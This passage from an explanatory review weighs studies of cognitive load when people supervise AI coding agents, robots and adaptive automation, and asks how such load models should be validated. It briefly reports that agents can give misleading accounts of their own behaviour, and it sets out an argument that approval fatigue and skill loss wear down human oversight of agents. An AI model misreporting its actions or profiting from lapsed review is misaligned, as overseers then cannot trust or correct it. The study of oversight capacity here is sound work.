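| The problem largely determines how long an intervention takes | Replanning a route takes about a minute | A review can take ten seconds or half an hour |
| Missed problems soon become visible | A drone lands in the wrong place | A fault may surface months later |

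The fan-out formula is misleading when checking is optional, because it gives the highest capacity to the engineer who checks least. Suppose an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then presents a change. If the engineer reads the change closely for 4 minutes, her calculated capacity is 12 / 4 + 1 = 4 agents. If she glances at it for 30 seconds, it is 12 / 0.5 + 1 = 25.

Careful checking would also cover the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chooses and its exchanges with other software modules, as well as the final code (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). Agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, say that in security work, reasoning traces arrive faster than anyone can read them.

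An engineer who supervises AI agents partly chooses her own task load, because she decides how much of their work to check. If her measured load is low, the agents may be doing good work that is easy to check, or she may have stopped checking.

### Reading code with an AI assistant

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used the detection response task (DRT) to measure load while people tried to understand code. Twenty computer science students read six pieces of Java code, each between about 30 and 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, they could ask the Gemini chatbot questions on a second screen. They then answered four multiple-choice questions without the AI, with the code still visible. Throughout, they responded to vibrations on the shoulder or arm by pressing a button on one thumb.

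| Measure | Result with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Response time overall | 11.2% slower |
| Response time while reading | 12.7% slower |
| Response time during the quiz | 6.9% slower |
| Signals answered in time | 93%, compared with 97% |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 3.22, compared with 3.23 |
| Raw TLX | No significant difference |

White and colleagues removed responses from periods when students were typing, because typing could delay the button press. Including those responses would have raised the overall slowdown to 13.5%. Typing also can't explain the slower responses during the quiz, when nobody typed. White and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that students who had relied on the AI understood the code less well and had to work harder once the AI was gone.

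They conclude that students did not notice the extra effort. That would be a dissociation between ratings and response times, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Students did not rate the AI-assisted tasks as significantly easier. The response-time analysis used 8,048 responses, whereas 20 students rating six tasks produce only 120 questionnaires, so a modest difference in ratings would have been much harder to detect. Students also filled in each questionnaire after the quiz, so each rating covered time both with and without the AI.

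The response-time result also has a statistical weakness. The analysis allowed each student to have a different average speed, but apparently assumed that the AI changed every student's speed by the same amount. With thousands of button presses from 20 people, this assumption can make the average effect look more certain than it is.

The average may also combine different ways of working. Some students used the AI only to confirm what they had already worked out, most used it as a guide while reading, and about a quarter largely read its explanations instead of the code. The researchers excluded one further volunteer, who never used the AI when it was available, from the analysis. Students in the first two groups had to compare the AI's account with their own, which may explain why the AI's help could add to the load of the task.

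### Writing code with an AI assistant

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) found signs of lower load when students coded with AI. Sixty students in Bari and Copenhagen each did two 20-minute Java tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. The researchers varied which task came first and which one used ChatGPT. They recorded EEG and eye movements at both sites, but skin conductance and heart rate variability only from the 34 students in Bari.

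| Measure | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of EEG theta to alpha | Lower with AI | No significant difference |
| Blink rate | No significant difference | Higher with AI |
| Skin conductance | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Heart rate variability | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Both differences usually accompany lower load. Burelli and colleagues interpret them as a sign that students were less cognitively engaged when they used AI, because they passed part of the work to the chatbot.

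The differences were small, and neither signal separated the conditions in both tasks. In the full analysis, whether students had AI and which task came first together explained only about 2% of the variation in the EEG ratio. The separate results for the first and second tasks also compare different groups of students, because each student did each task either with AI or without it. The effects of AI did not differ significantly between the first and second tasks, so the results do not show that EEG works early in a session and blinks work later.

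The conditions also differed in more than load. Students without AI had to write the whole solution, while students with AI also wrote prompts and read replies, so the two groups moved differently and looked at different things. Skin conductance and heart rate variability showed no difference between conditions, but this is weak evidence that these signals are useless, because fewer students supplied them.

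A more important result for modellers is that skin conductance and blinking related to performance differently with and without AI. In the early and middle parts of the tasks, skin conductance was related to how well students did when they worked without AI, but not when they used it. In the middle of the task, more blinking went with better performance without AI and worse performance with it. Burelli and colleagues ran many such tests, so individual results may not hold up. But if this pattern is real, a developer can't assume that a model trained on people coding alone will work when they use an assistant.

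### Why one experiment found more load and the other less

The AI had different roles in the experiments. In White and colleagues' experiment, students still had to understand the code themselves, so the chatbot gave them something extra to read and check. In Burelli and colleagues' experiment, students could have the chatbot produce code they would otherwise have written. An assistant could plausibly reduce the load of writing code and increase the load of reviewing it.

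Burelli and colleagues cite two earlier studies that suggest workload depends heavily on checking. Programmers in a study by Mozannar and colleagues spent 22.4% of their time verifying the AI's suggestions. In a study by Tang and colleagues, people who knew where the code came from performed better but had a higher workload. If a company told its engineers to check more carefully, their load might therefore rise because they were checking the AI's work better.

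Both 2026 experiments used students and short tasks, and neither tested someone supervising several agents for hours. Neither measured how many known AI errors the students caught, so the lower EEG ratio could mean that the students had spare capacity or that they were not checking the AI's work enough.

### A robot arm with less to check

Letting software do physical work can considerably reduce the load people report. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 people who moved rocks with a robot arm in a virtual lunar scene. In one mode, they steered the arm with a joystick. In the other, they looked at a rock or a destination and pressed a button to confirm it, and the robot carried out the movement. In some trials, they also had to respond to spoken messages, such as a low-oxygen alert, every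 8 to 15 seconds.

| Measure | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX | 32.5 | 18.3 |
| Time per rock | 47.7 s | 18.4 s |
| Successful placements on a small target | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Average error on a small target | 2.4 cm | 4.1 cm |

The ratings differed by 14.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 24. The spoken messages offer some support for this difference. People answered them equally fast and accurately in both modes, but the messages slowed work with the arm more when people used the joystick. This suggests that gaze control left them more spare capacity.

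Participants rated each mode only once, after all 12 trials, so the scores cannot show whether supervising the robot was still easier on the small targets, where it was less accurate. The scores may also partly reflect how much people liked finishing each rock in less than half the time.

The robot was also unusually easy to supervise. The simulator gave it the exact position of every rock, the robot highlighted its target before moving, and a badly placed rock was easy to spot. The engineer with coding agents has to check whether the result is right, which may be the hardest part of her job. The 14-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of what she would gain from using agents.

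### What four people can validate

*Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that asks users about their task and then writes a detailed prompt for a chatbot. Four people wearing 32-channel EEG caps worked on complex tasks with and without the system. All four gave lower TLX ratings with it, and the average score was 21.7, compared with 39.6 without it. The EEG ratio of theta to alpha was lower with the system for three of the four.

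Even four changes in the same direction are weak evidence. If the system made no difference and each person's score was equally likely to rise or fall, there would be 16 equally likely patterns. All four scores move the same way in two of them, so the probability of this happening by chance is 2/16 = 0.125. With only four people, no result from this test could reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With six people, the probability of all the scores moving the same way by chance would be 2/64, or about 0.03.

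The study provides even less evidence about whether EEG and ratings agree. The correlation between the changes in the two measures was −0.82, meaning that people with larger drops in the EEG ratio tended to have smaller drops in their ratings. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.996 to +0.67, so the true relationship could be anything from almost perfect disagreement to fairly strong agreement.

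Each participant also had a different task. The one whose EEG ratio rose was preparing teaching material on quantum computing, an unfamiliar subject, so either the person or the task could have caused the exception. Sankar and colleagues call their results exploratory and warn readers not to rely on their very large effect sizes. A developer could use such a study to check that the recording equipment works, but not to choose a criterion measure.

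### The "brain fry" survey

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for their Harvard Business Review article *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, which defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Participants described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches. According to Search Engine Journal, the survey took place in January 2026 and covered workers at large companies.

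The best-known figure is that 14% of those who used AI had experienced "brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the question was whether they had *ever* experienced it, so someone who had one bad afternoon would count the same as someone who felt exhausted every day. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software engineering and about 9% among managers and leaders.

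A survey like this can show that many workers recognise the experience and suggest which jobs to study. The people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, so supervision is a sensible place to look for overload. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* also distinguishes mental fatigue from burnout. People who used AI to replace routine tasks had lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue.

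The survey cannot show how much load anyone was under at a given time. Fatigue can follow overload, but also a long, dull shift or a bad night's sleep. The definition relies on people judging both that they were exhausted and that AI caused it, and people can misjudge the causes of their fatigue. A single survey also cannot show whether supervising agents tires people or whether people with the most demanding jobs are given the most agents. Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026) reports 33% higher decision fatigue among those affected, but this compares two kinds of self-reported fatigue in the same people.

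A stronger study would ask the same workers about their load several times a day and compare their answers with logs of how many agents they were running. Randomly varying the number of agents would help show whether it affects load.

### Estimating load from the surroundings

Developers may prefer to measure load with data that the workplace already collects, since few office workers would wear an EEG cap all day. Conklin and colleagues propose this approach for submarine crew members who review AI-generated security alerts while helping to run the combat systems. Under their rules, load would count as high if, for example, the vessel was tracking more than 15 nearby contacts or had made at least three manoeuvres in the past hour.

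For the engineer, a similar estimate might use the number of agents running, the length of the changes awaiting review and the meetings in her calendar. These would be easy to record, but they describe task load, so the estimate would be the same whether she read every line or approved everything unread. The submarine rules have a similar limitation, since they estimate load for a whole room instead of one person.

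Conklin and colleagues hypothesize that such data are linked to the quality of human review, but they have yet to test this. They also say that their proposal loses much of its advantage if the surroundings add nothing to what the AI's own confidence predicts.

### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent design gradually makes people worse at oversight. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

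1. Agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and nobody can test every possible sequence in advance, so people have to watch while the agents work.
2. The same person uses the agent for her own job and judges whether each action is safe, with more information than she can follow.
3. Repeated approval requests lead to *approval fatigue*, in which she stops paying close attention to what she approves.
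4. Because the agent does most of the work, she loses practice and knows less about the current state of the project.
5. She is then least able to intervene when it matters most. If developers use her approvals to train the agent, her poor decisions may also affect its later behaviour.

The fourth and fifth steps extend an argument Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people regain situation awareness. They want employers to rotate overseers and preserve their skills.

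There is some evidence for loss of skill. Burelli and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which people who used AI for unfamiliar coding tasks scored 17% lower on a later skills test. This supports the concern about learning, but it does not show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and may often be reasonable, but they fail when the plan or the tests are wrong.

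### How strong is the evidence for approval fatigue?

Few studies measure approval fatigue directly. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' accounts, including complaints that approving a coding agent's steps is mind-numbing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that reviewers can start to approve repeated requests by reflex, long before any failure reveals it. That is plausible, but it is not a measurement of how many errors reviewers miss.

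Older research on alarms has more data. Conklin and colleagues cite an industry report in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid, and frequent false alarms slowed responses to real emergencies. Approval requests may have a similar effect. Unlike an alarm, though, an approval request often stops the agent until the engineer answers, so she has a reason to click "approve" quickly even when she isn't tired.

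*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who gets tired to argue that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Suppose the engineer's agents take 1,000 actions in two weeks, 20 of which would cause damage. A filter sends her the 200 most suspicious actions, including 16 of the harmful ones. If she catches 90% of those 16, she stops about 14. If the agents ask about all 1,000 actions and her catch rate falls to 50%, she stops only 10. Asking about everything would be safer only if she still caught more than 72% of the harmful actions.

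The example shows only that the effect is possible. Its conclusion depends on how quickly a person's catch rate falls as requests increase, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* did not measure in people.

### What would count against the argument

An engineer who quickly approves 99% of requests may have stopped paying attention, or her agents may nearly always be right. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know which requests contain errors.

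Researchers could plant harmful requests in a safe copy of the company's system and randomly assign engineers to review few or many approval requests. If engineers caught the same share of harmful requests at 200 requests a day as at 20, even after several weeks, that would be strong evidence against approval fatigue. Researchers should vary the share of harmful requests separately, because rarity alone may also make people miss them. They should plant only a few, or engineers will become more suspicious than they would be at work.

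Researchers could test for skill loss by comparing engineers who use agents for several months with similar engineers who don't, and having both groups find faults without AI. If the agent users' ability to find faults didn't decline, that would count against the claim that supervision erodes it. Deliberate pauses, one of the proposed remedies, would look less useful if they slowed people down without helping them catch more errors.

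The system could still become safer even if overseers get worse at catching errors. Suppose agents make 20 harmful errors a month and the engineer misses 20% of them, so four get through. If better agents make only five errors but she now misses 60%, three get through. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that the remaining errors may be harder to spot or do more damage, so researchers should record both the number and severity of missed errors.

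The same experiments would help validate models of cognitive load. Approving requests without reading them takes little effort, so an estimator could correctly report low load just when oversight has failed. Catch rates for planted errors would help researchers interpret its output:

| Estimated load | Most planted errors caught | Most planted errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The engineer probably has spare capacity | She may have stopped checking or lack the necessary skill |
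| High | She is coping, but may have little capacity left | She may be overloaded, or the errors may be too hard to find |

A model trained only on TLX ratings or response times could not make these distinctions, and neither could a language model that forecasts people's TLX ratings, however accurately.

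## Deciding whether a model may steer automation

When software acts on a wrong estimate of an operator's load, it changes her job while she is doing it, whereas the same error in a report only misleads readers. Adaptive automation therefore needs a further kind of test, in which the model's output controls the help people get.

### How the loop works

Suppose the drone company lets its model decide when software should plan routes for the operator. The software repeats four steps:

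1. It estimates her load from recent heart and mouse data.
2. It compares the estimate with a threshold.
3. If the estimate is above the threshold, the software plans the routes. If it is below, she plans them herself.
4. Her load responds to the change, and the next estimate reflects the result.

An ordinary validation study has no fourth step, because its estimates don't affect the operator. When the model steers the automation, successful help lowers her load, the lower estimate makes the software withdraw the help, and her load rises again. The company can dampen this cycle with two thresholds, for example by starting help when the estimated probability of overload exceeds 0.7 and ending it only when the probability falls below 0.4. She may then get help for longer than she needs it.

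An estimate of load is only one possible trigger for automation. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues also list critical events, measured performance and models of operator behaviour. The company could switch on route planning whenever the forecast shows a gust. That rule needs no sensors, but it doesn't account for how tired the operator is.

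### How an accurate model can still make things worse

Automation can take over too late to help. Suppose a gust lasts 40 seconds and the model needs 20 seconds of data to detect the overload. The operator spends part of the remaining 20 seconds working out what the software has taken over, and soon afterwards the software hands the job back. Boehm and colleagues argue that this is why adaptive systems need to anticipate load, and they designed the predictors in their refuelling game to do so.

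A shorter averaging period reduces the delay but makes the software switch more often. *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (Prinzel, 1998) describes two small experiments that tested different switching rates on fixed schedules. In one, six pilots did a joystick tracking task more accurately when the automation cycled every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60. In the other, nine people also tracked best with 15-second cycles but rated that condition more demanding. Their brains also responded later and more weakly to tones in a second task, so they were probably more accurate because they worked harder.

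Operators may not notice when automation switches modes. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation’s Unintended Consequences*, had people do the Multi-Attribute Task Battery twice, once with manual tracking and once with automatic tracking. Six of the first seven participants did not realise that the software was doing the tracking, and they kept moving the joystick for the whole run although it had no effect. The display had four visual signs of the automatic mode, as well as a colour change and a different starting tone. Telling later participants to expect both modes solved the problem in that study. In the next study, the mode changed during a single 20-minute run, and 15 of the 40 participants did not immediately notice that tracking was automatic.

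Adjusting to a switch can also add load. In those 20-minute runs, people's pupils were wider in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before, and Rowan concludes that switching can raise load for up to 30 seconds. Each run had two segments with few events and two with many, so at least one of the three switches also changed the number of events. The analysis included event level as a factor, but may not have completely removed its effect on pupil size.

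*Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) found a similar drawback when people remotely controlled a pair of robot arms. Some had no assistance, some had fixed assistance, and some had assistance that adapted to their state. In the first task, the unassisted group reported the lowest mental and physical workload. The paper attributes this to the other groups having to learn how the automation would intervene, so a short trial may understate how useful the assistance would be after a month.

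Even when software removes work, the operator's load may take time to fall. Hunt and colleagues call this delay a "workload residue" in their experiment with changing numbers of drones.

### How often the alarm would be wrong

*Sensitivity* is the share of overloaded readings that a model flags, and *specificity* is the share of all other readings that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose both are 80%, the model gives a reading every 20 seconds, and the operator is overloaded in 5% of readings. An hour then contains 180 readings:

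| | Overloaded | Not overloaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7.2 | 34.2 | 41.4 |
| No alarm | 1.8 | 136.8 | 138.6 |
| Total | 9 | 171 | 180 |

About 7 alarms are true and 34 are false, so 17% of alarms are correct. In a laboratory experiment with equal numbers of easy and hard periods, 80% of the same model's alarms would be correct. Specificity would have to rise to about 96% for half of the alarms on a real shift to be correct.

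How much the false alarms matter depends on what the software does in response. There are nearly five for every true alarm, so to break even, a well-timed intervention has to do nearly five times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm. Briefly highlighting the drone that needs attention might meet that standard, but taking over route planning probably would not. If the operator needed 30 seconds to adjust after each of the 41 alarms, she could spend about 20 minutes of every hour adjusting. In response to some false alarms, the software would also take work away from her when she already had too little to do.

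The company could make the software wait for two alarms in a row. If the nine overloaded readings come in three one-minute episodes, and errors in successive readings are independent, false alarms would fall from 34 to about 7. But the model would catch an average of 2.3 of the three episodes instead of nearly all of them, and the software would react at least 20 seconds later than it would to a correct first alarm. In practice, the reduction in false alarms would be smaller because errors are not independent. A loose sensor or a cup of coffee affects many readings in a row.

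### Does the timing of the help matter?

If operators do better with adaptive automation than without it, the software may have helped at the right moments, or help at any moment might have worked as well. Experimenters can separate these explanations with a *yoked* control group. For each person in this group, the automation switches on and off at the same times as it did for a partner in the adaptive group, so she gets the same amount of help, but its timing doesn't depend on her own load. A random schedule with the same number of switches serves a similar purpose. Neither control shows whether adaptive help is better than leaving the automation on all the time.

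Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, built a closed loop to choose among several EEG indices of engagement, not to show that people performed better. They compared the indices under two rules. Under *negative feedback*, the software took over work when the index rose and gave it back when the index fell, which should keep a good index stable. *Positive feedback* reversed the rule, which should make a good index unstable. Beta power divided by combined alpha and theta power, the ratio that Stevens and colleagues later used, best matched the expected pattern.

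Prinzel then tested whether the loop helped people. Thirty-six participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while counting high tones, in two 16-minute trials. For 12 of them, software averaged the engagement index over 20 seconds, compared it with a resting baseline, and switched the tracking task between manual and automatic accordingly. Another 12 each received the switching schedule of a participant in the first group, and the last 12 had random schedules with the same number of switches.

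Average tracking error was 8.55 when people's own EEG timed the switches, 11.06 in the yoked group and 10.45 with random schedules. The average NASA-TLX score was 63.7 in the first group and about 88 in the other two. These averages include a trial with the reversed rule, which gave people the tracking task when their engagement was already high. The scores for counting tones, a measure of spare capacity, show the two rules separately:

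| Timing of switches | Normal rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own EEG | 94.3 | 83.3 |
| Partner's EEG (yoked) | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| Random | 85.0 | 84.3 |

This is good evidence that timing mattered in this task, because the same equipment gave no advantage when the rule was reversed. But under the normal rule, the software switched an average of 69 times in 16 minutes, or about once every 14 seconds. That may be tolerable with a circle and a joystick, but a drone operator could hardly hand over her route planning that often. Badly timed switches may also have disrupted the other two groups, which would explain part of the gap.

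The advantage did not clearly reappear when participants had more to do. Bailey and colleagues used the same index and a yoked group, but their participants also had to manage fuel tanks and catch failures in an automated monitoring system. Among the 36 people they analysed, the groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, failure detection or workload ratings (an average of 58.6 with EEG timing and 63.3 without). With only 18 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the drone company should not expect a difference in ratings close to Prinzel's 24 points.

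Letting people call for help themselves was no better. In a second experiment, participants could press the space bar to automate tracking for 10 seconds. They rated their workload higher than yoked partners who got the same help without asking (73.5 versus 60.5), and they managed the fuel less accurately. Bailey and colleagues suggest that deciding when to ask for help was an extra task. Longer periods of help might have required fewer decisions.

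### Tests with air traffic controllers and pilots

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* tested EEG-triggered automation in a realistic air traffic control simulator with 12 students near the end of their three-year training. When the EEG-based workload estimate was high, the software hid aircraft irrelevant to the student's sector, suppressed non-critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft that was calling, and made collision warnings more conspicuous. Each student completed one scenario with the adaptation and one without it.

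That design compares help with no help, so even a large improvement would not show that the timing mattered. Students might have done just as well with the simpler screen throughout. The classifier was about 75% accurate on its calibration data, and the analysis covered five easy minutes and five hard ones from each scenario. If sensitivity and specificity were both 75%, three quarters of the alarms would be correct with this even split, but only 14% would be correct if overload occurred in 5% of readings.

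Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, applied EEG-based adaptation to the opposite danger from overload, that controllers lose track of what a highly automated system is doing. Software that responds to both overload and underload has to distinguish them, because the right response to one can be harmful in the other.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk. The system it describes used blood-flow measurements to adjust the guidance that a language model gave pilots during a preflight checklist in virtual reality. Its rules gave underloaded pilots more detail, through more channels, and gave overloaded pilots only the essentials. Because activity at the front of the brain can drop in overload, an estimator could mistake an overloaded pilot for an underloaded one, and the system would then send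 more information.

Eight licensed pilots tried the adaptive guidance, a random version and a baseline. Wen and colleagues report that with the adaptive version, pilots were in the optimal range for working memory and perception more often and finished sooner. Including the random version makes the study more informative than a comparison of help with no help, but eight people are too few to establish a difference in speed. Wen and colleagues also do not list attention, the third aspect of load that the system estimated, among the improvements. If the load results came from the same classifiers that controlled the guidance, they are not independent evidence that the pilots' load improved. The evaluation of SAHRTA had the same weakness.

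Developers can find some problems before they let a model's output control the automation. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) lists a classifier's output for 14 people who did five flight-training trials in a fixed order, from easiest to hardest. The classifier reported high load for 7 people in the easiest trial, and for 4, 6, 7 and 5 people in the next four. It classified five people as "low" in every trial and two as "high" in every trial. Practice may have offset the rising difficulty. But if the output mostly reflects lasting differences between people, a system that adds difficulty whenever load is low would keep making the task harder for the same five people, however hard it became.

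### A validation study with scheduled automation

Software could also steer automation without sensors, using workload forecast from the task. *Assessing Cognitive Workload Prediction Models Using a Continuous Subjective Approach* (Rowan, 2024) presents a validation of such forecasts for adaptive automation. The paper, number 24201 from the military training and simulation conference I/ITSEC, uses the 20-minute runs from the 2023 thesis. Every minute, the experimenter said "workload", and each of the 40 participants rated theirs as a percentage of their maximum.

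The tracking task switched between manual and automatic after 5, 10 and 15 minutes, regardless of the participants' load. The study therefore tested whether IMPRINT, the task-modelling program, could forecast load while automation changed, but not whether its forecasts could be used to decide when to change it. The table averages the forecasts for the four groups of participants and compares them with the ratings.

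| Condition | Forecast | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Few events | 26.7 | 38.8 |
| Many events | 32.5 | 48.8 |
| Automatic tracking | 18.0 | 37.0 |
| Manual tracking | 41.2 | 50.5 |

The forecasts were right about the direction of both effects but not their relative size. Automating the tracking lowers load four times as much as reducing the number of events in the model, but only about 1.4 times as much in people's ratings. With manual tracking, the model predicts nearly the same load for the quiet and busy segments (about 40 and 42), even though the busy ones had 12 radio messages instead of 3 and 20 pump problems instead of 2.

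Rowan bases the claim of validation largely on a graph of the ratings over a forecast, and gives no correlation coefficient. The graph combines the ratings of all 40 people with the forecast for one group, although the groups went through the conditions in different orders. The experimenter also delayed the prompts for ratings during radio messages, when the forecast load tends to peak. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about the peaks, which matter most to software that steps in when load exceeds a threshold.

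The thesis also adds a task to the model for each switch, with a demand score of 7.6, compared with 11.3 for manual tracking and 1.7 for automatic tracking. This is a sensible response to the pupil results, but Rowan took the new task's ratings from the program's standard scale, and the same participants' data had suggested the change, so testing it properly would require new participants.

### What evidence each use requires

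To compare designs, the company needs evidence that the model ranks them in the same order as operators' ratings and performance do. The test should cover the kind of choice the company faces and include designs that were not used to build the model. Rowan's model correctly ranks automatic tracking as less demanding than manual tracking, but it would be a poor guide to whether automating the tracking or reducing the number of events would help more. It forecasts a load of 23 for busy segments with automatic tracking and 40 for quiet segments with manual tracking. If the two effects on people's ratings add up, the corresponding ratings would be about 42 and 46. The company can limit the consequences of such an error by trying the top-ranked design with a few operators before it buys the system.

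For staffing, the model has to predict the fleet size at which performance starts to fail. The company should record that prediction in advance, then give new operators fleets below, at and above the predicted limit, and measure missed alerts and waiting times. Sessions should be as long as real shifts and include bad weather and long quiet periods. The company should also look at the operators who struggle most, because a limit that suits the average operator will be too high for many others.

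Real-time control requires the most evidence. The model must first work for new operators doing the actual job, because its confidence can become badly misleading on a new task. The company can then run it silently during ordinary shifts, with no effect on the automation, and count how often it would have stepped in and how many of those alarms preceded real trouble. If the number of false alarms is tolerable, the next step is an experiment that compares adaptive help with simpler alternatives:

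| Adaptive help does no better than | What the company should conclude, if the study was large enough |
|---|---|
| No help | The help is not worth its costs |
| Help that stays on throughout | It can leave the automation on |
| Help whenever the forecast shows a gust | The load estimates add nothing useful |
| A yoked schedule | Matching help to the operator's own load adds nothing |

The outcome should be something the model does not calculate, such as missed alerts or how long drones wait. The company should also record switches that operators fail to notice and errors in the half minute after each switch. The trial should last weeks, because operators will learn how the software behaves and may change how they work. It needs to be even longer if the software also keeps learning, as in *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance*, where the system and the user adapt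 to each other.

A good result justifies only the kind of help that the company tested. If the software has proved useful in hiding irrelevant drones, it still needs a separate trial before it may take over their routes, because a false alarm would then do much more harm. In that trial, the operator should always be able to see what the software has taken over and take it back.
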